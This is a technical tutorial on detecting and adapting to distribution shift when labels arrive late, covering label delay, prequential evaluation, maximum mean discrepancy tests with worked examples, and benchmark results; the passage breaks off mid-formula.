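# Detecting and adapting to distribution shift when labels arrive late

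## Late labels and the kinds of distribution shift

Many machine learning models have to make predictions long before anyone can check them. In iron ore sintering, for example, a plant burns a blend of fine ore and fuel on a moving belt until the ore fuses, then cools and crushes the product. Operators want to know the product's chemistry early enough to adjust the process, and a model can estimate it from readings such as temperature, moisture and air flow. A laboratory measures the true values after production, so the model makes each new estimate before its latest ones have been checked. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) studies a plant where each example covers a production cycle of about two hours and the latest usable laboratory results are always some cycles old.

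A prediction's label is its true answer, and the label delay, which much of the literature calls verification latency, is the time between making the prediction and receiving the label. A distribution shift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, as can happen when ore blends change, machines wear out, or fraudsters adapt. The difficulty comes from having shift and delay together, because without shift, old examples would be as good a guide as new ones and the delay would do little harm.

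Label delays range from hours to years, and those in card fraud are among the better measured. In the working system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Online shops often wait longer because their label is the chargeback, a refund that the cardholder's bank initiates. The cardholder must first notice the misuse and then file a dispute, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. Visa allows 120 calendar days for fraud disputes, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, so a shop may have to wait about four months to be reasonably sure that a purchase was genuine.

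Labels take even longer to arrive in lending. The credit model in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) predicts whether a customer will default within nine months of opening an account, so the label for a customer who doesn't default arrives only after nine months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 12 to 36 months as the usual delay in credit scoring. In forecasting, the delay depends on the forecast horizon. If a model forecasts electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours, its operator can check the first value after an hour and the whole forecast only after a day.

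### What is known at time t

One input or batch of inputs arrives at each time step, and its labels arrive after a delay of d steps. When the input for step t arrives, the data fall into three periods.

| Steps | What has arrived | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to t−d | inputs and labels | labelled history |
| t−d+1 to t−1 | inputs only | pending inputs |
| t | an input, with no prediction yet | current input |

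Suppose the sinter laboratory took eight hours, or four cycles. At cycle 100, the labelled history would end at cycle 96 and cycles 97 to 99 would be pending. Cycle 100 would join them once the model had made its prediction. Papers can differ by one step in how they count. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the labels for step t−d arrive just after the model has predicted step t, rather than just before.

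Late labels delay the detection of errors. If a shift happens at step s, the first label from after the shift arrives at step s+d, by which time the model has made d predictions under the new conditions without feedback. An alarm that needs m labelled examples from after the shift cannot sound before step s+d+m−1. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the size of this lag with a simulated mental-health classifier and an alarm that sounds when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) drops more than 5% below its baseline. Each step stood for about 1.7 days. With labels a week (four steps) late, the alarm lagged by several steps. With labels a month (18 steps) late, it never sounded within the 20-step simulation, which is unsurprising because only the labels from the first step or two arrived before the simulation ended.

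The other problem is that the training data are old. Botos and colleagues point out that a model that learns only from labelled examples stays at least d steps behind the inputs it has to make predictions for. Retraining more often does not help, because the newest labelled example is still d steps old. Their example is recovery after surgery. Doctors need several weeks of checks across many patients to tell a normal recovery from a complication. By the time someone has labelled the cases and trained a model on them, new patients may be following a pattern missing from the training data.

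Label delay matters more when the data change quickly. A ten-day delay is a serious problem if fraud patterns change within two weeks, but only a nuisance if they take a year. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, divide the delay by the time a shift takes to complete, and run their simulations at ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. Institutions can add further delays. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period", and notes that banks must also validate software before they deploy it. With both delays, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

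### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write x for an input and y for its label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first product combines the frequency of each input with the probability of each label given the input. The second combines the frequency of each label with the distribution of inputs with that label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

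Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. For example, a lender's applicants with steady incomes might default 2% of the time, and those with irregular incomes 10%. If the share of applicants with steady incomes falls from 80% to 50%, the overall default rate rises from 3.6% to 6%, even though neither group has become riskier.

Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, suppose 80% of a clinic's patients with a certain infection have a fever, as do 10% of its other patients. If an outbreak raises the infected share from 10% to 30%, the share of all patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%, even though the fever rate within each group is unchanged.

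Under concept drift, P(y|x) changes. Suppose the lender still gets its original mix of applicants, but a recession raises the default rates to 5% and 20%, so an identical application now carries a higher risk.

These definitions overlap. In the clinic, the probability that a feverish patient has the infection rises from 47% to 77%, so P(y|x) changes there too. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, class a change in label frequencies among the shifts that leave the decision boundary valid. This holds for a fixed classifier's recall and specificity (the shares of infected and uninfected patients that it classifies correctly), but not for the probability of infection that a doctor should infer from a fever. It seems best to distinguish label shift from concept drift by what causes P(y|x) to change. Under label shift, the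 new P(y|x) can be calculated by multiplying each class's old probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Concept drift is then a change in P(y|x) that class frequencies do not explain, and no such formula can correct for it.

Papers define the types of drift differently. Awad and Sengar use "virtual" drift for a change in P(x) alone and "real" drift for a change in P(y|x). *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "virtual" for a change in P(x|y). Many papers, including the sinter study, use "concept drift" for any shift.

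Until the labels arrive, only P(x) can be observed. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), so it can be detected given enough data. Label shift usually can be too, because P(x) is the sum of P(y) P(x|y) over the classes, and a new mix of classes produces a new mix of inputs unless the classes' inputs look alike. Concept drift may not change P(x) at all. In the recession the lender receives the same kinds of applications as before, in the same proportions, so no test on the applications can find a difference, however large the sample. When Solozobov injected shifts into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, a label-free monitor detected covariate shift and mixed shifts in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

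Even when a change is visible, its cause may not be. Suppose the clinic knows only that its fever rate has risen from 17% to 31%. An outbreak would explain the rise, but so would a new thermometer that reads high, registering a fever in 90% of infected patients and 24% of the rest, with infection still at 10%. After an outbreak, a patient with a fever has a 77% chance of being infected; with the faulty thermometer, the chance is 29%. The old model's estimate of 47% is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and the clinic cannot tell which case it faces from the fever readings alone. Most real shifts are probably mixtures. Zhao and colleagues describe sintering as a process in which the inputs, the labels and the relation between them all keep changing. A change in the inputs is then a reason to suspect that P(y|x) has changed too, but it does not measure that change.

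### Fixed, random and infinite delay

In the timeline above, every label takes the same d steps to arrive. Nine-month default labels and scheduled annotation jobs come close to this. More often the delay is random, so some of last week's labels may have arrived while some of last month's are still missing. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) also includes infinite delay, where labels never arrive.

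*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) has a compact notation that covers all of these. Let oᵢ be the time at which the label of input i becomes available, with oᵢ = ∞ if it never does. The labelled examples on hand at time t are

Sₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t}

With a fixed delay, oᵢ = i+d, and the set is again everything up to step t−d. With random delays, the average number of pending inputs settles at the arrival rate times the mean delay. For example, a shop with 1,000 purchases a day and a mean delay of ten days has about 10,000 purchases awaiting labels at any moment.

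Random delays do more damage when their length depends on the label. In fraud detection, fraudulent transactions are labelled quickly, while most genuine ones are labelled genuine only after a set period without a complaint, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). If a shop learns of 30% of its frauds within a day and confirms no genuine purchases that fast, every labelled example it has from yesterday is a fraud. A model trained on the most recent labels would greatly overestimate the fraud rate.

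Infinite delay, where the label never arrives, is also common. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Other labels arrive early but can change later. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) studies mortgages, where a loan that has not defaulted so far is labelled good but may still default years later.

### Scoring predictions made before their labels arrive

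Researchers who work on data streams usually score models by test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts each example first; the label then scores that prediction, and only afterwards does the model train on the example. The error after t examples is the average loss so far:

E(t) = (1/t) Σ loss(yₖ, ŷₖ), summed over k = 1, …, t

Here ŷₖ is the prediction for example k. The procedure tests the model on each example before training on it, so it needs no separate test set. But it assumes that each label arrives before the next input.

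When labels are late, the evaluator needs a queue. In Awad and Sengar's version, each new input enters the queue with the model's prediction and its arrival time. When the label arrives, the evaluator removes the entry from the queue and scores the stored prediction against the label, and the model trains on the example. With a fixed delay d, the error known at time t is an average over examples 1 to t−d, and the latest d predictions have no score yet.

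Storing the original prediction matters because the model may change before the label arrives. Suppose the sinter model predicts a basicity (roughly, the ratio of lime to silica) of 1.90 for cycle 40, and the laboratory reports 2.00 at cycle 44. By then, the model has trained on labels from earlier cycles and would predict 1.97 for cycle 40. The error to record is 0.10, not 0.03, because 1.90 was the prediction the operators had when they needed one. Some evaluations also record refined predictions, made while the label is still pending, and Awad and Sengar report both the original and refined predictions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* considers this approach interesting for flight data but infeasible for fraud detection and online credit scoring, where the system cannot repeatedly request new predictions for the same case.

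Even with a queue, the score is out of date. According to Prati and de Faria, it is also biased if either the delay or the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. For example, a shop would get a biased result if it scored its fraud model on yesterday's confirmed cases.

Experiments on archived data carry a further risk because the file already contains every label. If a simulation trains at step t on a label from later than step t−d, the model learns from a label that would not yet have been available in use. This mistake is easy to make in forecasting. At hour t, the newest 24-hour forecast whose outcomes are all known is the one made at hour t−24, but the file also contains the inputs and outcomes for later forecasts.

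### Detection and adaptation

While the labels are pending, whoever runs the model has two tasks, detection and adaptation. Detection means deciding from the unlabeled inputs whether the distribution has shifted since some reference period and, ideally, whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance. Adaptation means changing the model before it predicts, using old labeled examples and new unlabeled inputs. A team can adapt its model at every step without ever testing for a shift, or detect a shift and leave the model unchanged. Adaptation needs stronger assumptions than detection. A test can establish that P(x) has changed without assuming anything about P(y|x), but an update made before the labels arrive must assume something about P(y|x), such as that old examples resembling today's inputs still have the right labels.

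## The maximum mean discrepancy test step by step

To detect a shift before the labels arrive, an operator compares two sets of inputs. The reference window holds inputs from a period when the model worked well, usually part of the labelled history. The current window holds recent inputs, most of which have no labels yet. Two samples differ a little even when they come from the same distribution, so the operator has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

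In the two-sample problem, the reference inputs x₁, …, xₘ come from a distribution P and the current inputs y₁, …, yₙ come from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and a test rejects it when a score exceeds a threshold. The test's level, α, is the false alarm rate the operator accepts, commonly 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a given shift.

Older tests work well for a single variable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distribution curves. But testing each sensor separately misses changes in how the sensors vary together. If temperature and air flow used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may still have the same distribution as before. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel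 Two-Sample Test*, built it from a similarity score called a kernel.

### From similarity scores to a distance

A kernel k(x, y) takes two inputs and returns a number that is high when they are alike. The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the bandwidth σ is larger. With σ = 1, its value is 0.607 for two numbers one unit apart, 0.135 for two units, and 0.011 for three.

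Every valid kernel is also an inner product. Some mapping φ turns each input into a list of features, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. Averaging φ(x) over P gives the mean embedding of P, and the MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q. Multiplying out the squared distance leaves only kernel values, so nobody has to compute the features:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

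Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The result is positive if inputs resemble other inputs from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other distribution.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions up to a fixed size in the kernel's function space. Gretton and colleagues call the function with the largest difference the witness, and it shows where the distributions differ. They plot it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which a comparison of means and variances could not tell apart. The witness is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

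Whether an MMD of zero implies equal distributions depends on the kernel. With k(x, y) = xy, the only feature is x, so the MMD is the difference in means, which is zero between {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but not in the weight of the tails. A kernel is characteristic if distinct distributions always have distinct mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of the squared distance.

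If the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, an MMD of zero with the Gaussian kernel implies that P and Q are equal. An MMD of zero means that every function in the kernel's space has the same average under P and Q. For any continuous function f and any ε > 0, that space contains a function that stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. The averages of f under P and Q therefore differ by at most 2ε, and since ε can be as small as we like, the averages are equal. Two distributions are equal if every continuous function has the same average under both, so P and Q are equal.

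This result is about distributions, and a finite sample may not show a difference between them. Gretton and colleagues give an example where every test fails. They draw m² points from P and define Q as the uniform distribution over those points. More often than not, m draws from Q contain no repeats, in which case they look exactly like m draws from P.

### Two estimators and a worked example

Replacing the expectations with averages over the two windows gives the biased estimator:

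MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums include each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and pushes the score up. The unbiased estimator leaves those terms out:

MMD²_u = (1/m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Take a reference window {0, 1}, a current window {2, 3} and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The similarities are:

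| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| **1** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **2** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| **3** | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

The average kernel value within the reference window is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the current window has the same average. The average between the windows is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The biased score is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16, and it cannot exceed 2. The unbiased score uses 0.607 for each within-window average, which gives 0.77.

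### The permutation test

A score of 1.16 sounds high, but with so few inputs it might be luck. If nothing has changed, it is arbitrary which inputs ended up in which window, and every other way of dividing them was equally likely. The permutation test compares the actual division with the alternatives:

1. Compute the score for the actual windows.
2. Pool the inputs, shuffle them, deal them into two windows of the original sizes and compute the score again.
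3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Take the share of divisions, including the actual one, that score at least as high as the actual one. This share is the p-value, and the test sounds an alarm if it is at most α.

Four inputs can be divided in only three ways if the order of the windows is ignored:

| Division | Biased score | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.162 | 0.769 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.567 | −0.124 |
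| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.220 | −0.645 |

The actual division scores highest, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with two inputs per window, however far apart the windows are. The lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10 with three inputs per window, 2/70 = 0.029 with four and 2/252 = 0.008 with five, so a test at the 5% level needs at least four per window.

With 20 inputs on each side, there are more than 100 billion possible divisions, so software samples them at random. With B random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses 1,999 shuffles for one of its comparison methods, which allows p-values down to 0.0005. The shuffles take little compute because the software calculates the similarities only once, and each shuffle changes only which similarities go into which average.

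The test keeps its nominal false alarm rate only if the inputs are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Consecutive sensor readings usually are not, and repeating the test every hour adds more false alarms, so a live monitor needs further corrections.

### What the score looks like when nothing has changed

The biased score is positive on average even without a shift. To calculate its expected value in that case, suppose both windows hold m independent inputs from the same distribution, k(x, x) = 1, and κ is the mean similarity of two independent inputs.

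The first sum in the estimator has m² terms. Of these, m compare an input with itself and equal 1, and the other m(m−1) have expected value κ. The expected average within a window is therefore

(1/m²)[m + m(m−1)κ] = κ + (1−κ)/m

The same holds for the other window, while the average between windows has expected value κ. So

E[MMD²_b] = 2[κ + (1−κ)/m] − 2κ = (2/m)(1−κ)

This is the square of a bias term that Gretton and colleagues derive. With windows of different sizes, the factor 2/m becomes 1/m + 1/n. In the worked example, the six pairs of distinct inputs in the pool have a mean similarity of 0.350, so the formula gives (2/2)(1 − 0.350) = 0.650, which equals the average of the three biased scores in the table.

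For a single standard normal input and a bandwidth of 1, κ is 1/√3, or 0.577. With no shift, the average score is then 0.042 for windows of 20, 0.017 for windows of 50, and 0.0017 for windows of 500. The score for windows of 50 is as large as the true squared MMD for a shift in the mean of 0.3 standard deviations. An operator who fixed the threshold at 0.02 would get constant false alarms with windows of 20 and miss real shifts with windows of 500. A raw score therefore means little without knowing what scores to expect for that window size and kernel when nothing has changed. The permutation test works this out automatically.

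When nothing has changed, the unbiased estimator averages zero, as the three unbiased scores in the table do. Individual scores still vary around zero, so they need a threshold too. When the windows are the same size, both estimators give the same p-value because their scores rise and fall together. The pool's total similarity is fixed, so any shuffle that raises the similarity within windows lowers it between them.

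Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution. For the biased squared score, the threshold is (2/m)(1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))². At the 5% level with windows of m = 50, this is 0.48, about 28 times the no-shift average in the example above, so only very large shifts would exceed it. They tried this kind of threshold on gene-activity data from healthy and tumour tissue, with 25 samples a side and 12,600 variables. The test never detected a difference in 1,000 repetitions, whereas it detected one 99% of the time with a threshold from resampling the pooled data.

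### Choosing the bandwidth

A badly chosen bandwidth can make the test useless. If σ is 0.1 in the worked example, the kernel treats no two inputs as similar, so all three divisions score 1.000 and the p-value is 1. If σ is 100, it treats all inputs as nearly identical, and the actual division scores 0.0004. The shuffled scores shrink too, so the low score is not itself a problem, but a Gaussian kernel this wide responds almost only to differences in the mean. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, gives the limits for any P and Q: the biased score tends to 1/m + 1/n as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and to zero as the bandwidth grows.

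The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between inputs in the pool (1.5 in the example). It has no theoretical justification, and its results are mixed. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues found that it gave the most power for normal distributions with different means, but that much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. A bandwidth copied from a paper may also need converting, because kernel formulas differ. Schrab's Gaussian kernel omits the factor 2, so a bandwidth of 1 there equals 0.71 here.

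### Learned and combined kernels

Some shifts are hard to detect with a Gaussian kernel, whatever its bandwidth. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with data in nine clusters. The clusters have the same centres under P and Q, but they are round under P and each stretched differently under Q. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, so the test needs many samples to detect the difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues instead pass the inputs through a neural network, compare the network's features with a Gaussian kernel, and train the network to maximise the test's power.

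Training for the highest MMD would not work, because multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies the score without changing the test. For large samples of n a side, Liu and colleagues give the power as approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/s − r/(√n · s))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r is the threshold for n times the score, and s measures how much the score varies from sample to sample under the shift. The first term dominates as n grows, so they maximise MMD²/s. The training has to use different data from the test. Otherwise the network would learn accidental differences between the windows, and a valid permutation test would have to retrain it after every shuffle. Their solution is to train on part of each window and test on the rest. This is a real cost when the current window holds only a few dozen pending inputs.

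Two methods from 2023 avoid splitting the data by combining many fixed kernels. MMDAgg runs a test for each bandwidth and corrects for the number of tests. MMD-FUSE rescales each kernel's score, then merges the scores with a soft maximum, (1/λ) log(average of exp(λ × score)). *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) points out that the highest score alone would be a poor statistic, because adding a kernel can never lower it, even if the kernel is irrelevant.

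Adding kernels doesn't always help. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combined 20 kernels on the nine-cluster data and found that some random subsets of five had more power. They also cite an earlier result that increasing the number of kernels in MMDAgg from 10 to 100 and then 1,000 brought no improvement. Kernels that respond to the same feature of the data add little, and weak ones weaken the combination. Their method learns a set of kernels that are individually strong but whose scores are not closely correlated. In their experiments, it had more power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the deep kernels on all three two-sample benchmarks: the clusters, real against generated handwritten digits, and two versions of the ImageNet photo collection. However, it again requires splitting the data. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE remain standard baselines, and *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*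 used both in October 2026.

### Cost

The full test compares every input with every other, so the computation grows with (m + n)². Two windows of 1,000 inputs each need a table of 4 million similarities, and two windows of 100,000 need 40 billion. Using c kernels and B shuffles multiplies the computation by roughly cB.

Gretton and colleagues give a cheap alternative that uses each input once. It takes the inputs two at a time from each window and computes

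k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

then moves on to x₃, x₄, y₃ and y₄, and averages the results. The cost grows only in proportion to the sample, the memory needed stays constant, and the average is approximately normal, so no shuffling is needed. It is noisier for a given sample. On three of their four datasets it reached the same error rate as the full test with much less computing but far more data, and on the fourth, recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, the two cost about the same.

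Other methods fall in between. Schrab describes incomplete statistics, which average over only some of the pairs. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) lists ACTT, a version of MMDAgg that compresses the samples first. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) derives the large-sample distribution of its score under the null hypothesis, so the test doesn't need shuffles. It also extends this approach to several kernels.

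In many late-label settings, the computing time hardly matters. A sinter plant with a two-hour cycle produces 84 inputs a week, and the full test runs quickly on a few hundred inputs. A payment network with millions of transactions a day should process each transaction only once, because it has enough data to use it inefficiently.

### High-dimensional inputs

The MMD once had a reputation for coping well with many variables. One reason was an experiment by Gretton and colleagues, in which the power to separate two normal distributions with different means barely fell as the number of variables, d, rose to 2,500. Reddi and colleagues explained that the means in that experiment differed in every coordinate, so each new variable added evidence. They propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart, fixed as d grows. For normal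 distributions with unit variance, this divergence is half the squared distance between the means. A one-unit shift in a single coordinate keeps it at 1/2 for any d, while a one-unit shift in every coordinate makes it d/2. When they shifted only one coordinate, power fell as d grew for every bandwidth they tried.

With the median bandwidth, the MMD formula gives a true squared MMD of about 0.028 for a one-unit shift in one coordinate when d is 10, and about 0.0003 when d is 1,000. The squared MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, while the random scatter in the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. As d grows, the scatter therefore becomes larger relative to the squared MMD, and the shift becomes harder to detect.

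The reputation also came from a theorem that the error in estimating the MMD does not depend on the dimension d. Reddi and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that it implies little about power. An estimate that is accurate to within 0.001 for every d can still be useless for detecting a true value of 0.0003.

### What to feed the test

A 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 variables, so testing raw images is unpromising. One option is to compress each input first, for example with principal components or a neural network's internal features. Liu and colleagues warn that features learned for another task help only if they happen to capture the difference between P and Q, which is hard to know in advance. Compression also maps many inputs to the same output, so it can hide a shift entirely.

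Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed testing the deployed model's own predictions. Their black box shift detection compares the predictions on the reference window with those on the current window, using any two-sample test. Under label shift this loses nothing essential, as the clinic from the previous section illustrates. Suppose its model simply predicts an infection whenever a patient has a fever. Fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so if a share π of patients is infected, the model flags a share

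0.8π + 0.1(1−π)

The flagged share rises steadily with the infection rate π, so it changes if and only if π does. We can also calculate the new rate from the flagged share, since a share of 31% implies that π is 30%.

With more classes, the same reasoning requires a confusion matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of each combination of predicted and true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class frequencies change, provided that the shift is a pure label shift, the reference data contain every class that now occurs, and the confusion matrix is invertible. Under these conditions, the result holds even if the model is biased or inaccurate. In the clinic, the matrix is invertible as long as the model flags infected and uninfected patients at different rates.

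Under other shifts, a real change in the distribution of predictions still means that the distribution of inputs has changed, because the same distribution of inputs would produce the same distribution of predictions. But the inputs can change in ways that don't affect the predictions. The method also cannot confirm that a shift is a label shift. The clinic's faulty thermometer would raise the flagged share just as an outbreak would, and the estimate of infections would wrongly rise.

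Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small network trained for five passes over 20,000 images. They removed some fives from the reference data and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the network's outputs. With half the fives removed, this test had more power than a fast kernel test on the raw images, and training the network further increased the power.

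### Failing Loudly

That experiment covered one kind of shift, which met the method's assumptions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a much broader comparison on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. From each collection, they kept 10,000 images as reference data and altered another 10,000 to simulate shifts. The tests compared the reference images with between 10 and 10,000 of the altered ones at the 5% significance level.

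They used ten kinds of shift. Three added random noise to the pixels, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100. Three combined rotation, sideways movement and zoom, from small (up to 10 degrees of rotation) to large (up to 90). One made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. One, called knock-out, removed images of one class. Another combined knock-out with medium rotation, movement and zoom, and the last applied the same medium changes to a test set containing only that class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. There were 30 runs for each shift and sample size, covering two datasets, three percentages and five random splits.

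The researchers ran the tests on either raw pixels or one of several compressed versions, most of which had 32 variables. The compression methods included principal components, random projections, and both trained and untrained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it). For black box shift detection, they used an image classifier's outputs, either its ten class probabilities or only its predicted class. They then ran either an MMD test with a single Gaussian kernel and a median bandwidth, or a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each variable. With K variables, the KS version signals a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. They also trained a domain classifier to tell reference images from altered ones and checked whether it did better than chance on images held back from training.

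The table gives the share of shifts that the main combinations detected, averaged over all ten kinds. The MMD tests stopped at 1,000 images because of the computation they require.

| Test and input | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS, class probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD, raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
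| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| MMD, class probabilities | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| Chi-squared, predicted class | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Separate KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Keeping only the predicted class discarded much of the information. The domain classifier did badly with few images, probably because half of them were used to train it. The researchers were surprised that the separate tests performed about as well as the MMD despite their strict correction.

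The averages hide large differences between shifts. The next table shows the best combination of each type: KS on class probabilities and MMD on the untrained autoencoder.

| Shift | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
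| Medium image change | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| One class only, medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with 10,000 images, the KS tests detected small noise in only 10% of runs, little more than the false alarm rate they allow. Knock-out was also hard to detect, because removing 10% of one of ten classes lowers its share of the data only from 10% to 9.1%, and in a sample of 1,000 the share varies by about that much by chance. The other shifts were harder to detect when they affected a smaller fraction of images. With 100 images, the KS tests detected 64% of shifts that affected every relevant image but 25% of those that affected a tenth of them.

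The tests also detected a shift in unaltered data. MNIST has an official split between training and test images, which users generally treat as random. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier, which is often the case with detected shifts.

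The kernel test in this comparison used a single Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth, a common default in 2018. The learned and combined kernels described above have since beaten simple kernels on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks pose different problems, such as telling real digits from generated ones, so they don't show whether a newer kernel test would beat separate KS tests on these ten shifts. The case for testing a model's outputs is less affected, because the main benefit is reducing thousands of variables to a few that matter for the prediction. Testing outputs also takes almost no extra computation, since a deployed classifier already computes its class probabilities for every input.

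## Running a shift detector on live data

A permutation test compares two fixed sets of inputs once. A monitor repeats the test as new inputs arrive, so its operator must also decide how long the window of recent inputs should be, what to compare it with, how often to test, what score should trigger an alarm, and what to do after an alarm. For example, a short-term lender might make 100 loans a day and learn 30 days later whether each borrower repaid.

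### Window length

Longer windows detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. For a small shift in the mean, the squared MMD is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, while the random scatter in the score is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Detecting a shift half as large therefore takes about four times as many inputs.

Just after a shift, the current window still contains old inputs. If a share a of the window comes from the new distribution Q and the rest from the old distribution P, the window's mean embedding has moved only a fraction a of the way from P's to Q's. The squared MMD is then

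a² × MMD²(P, Q)

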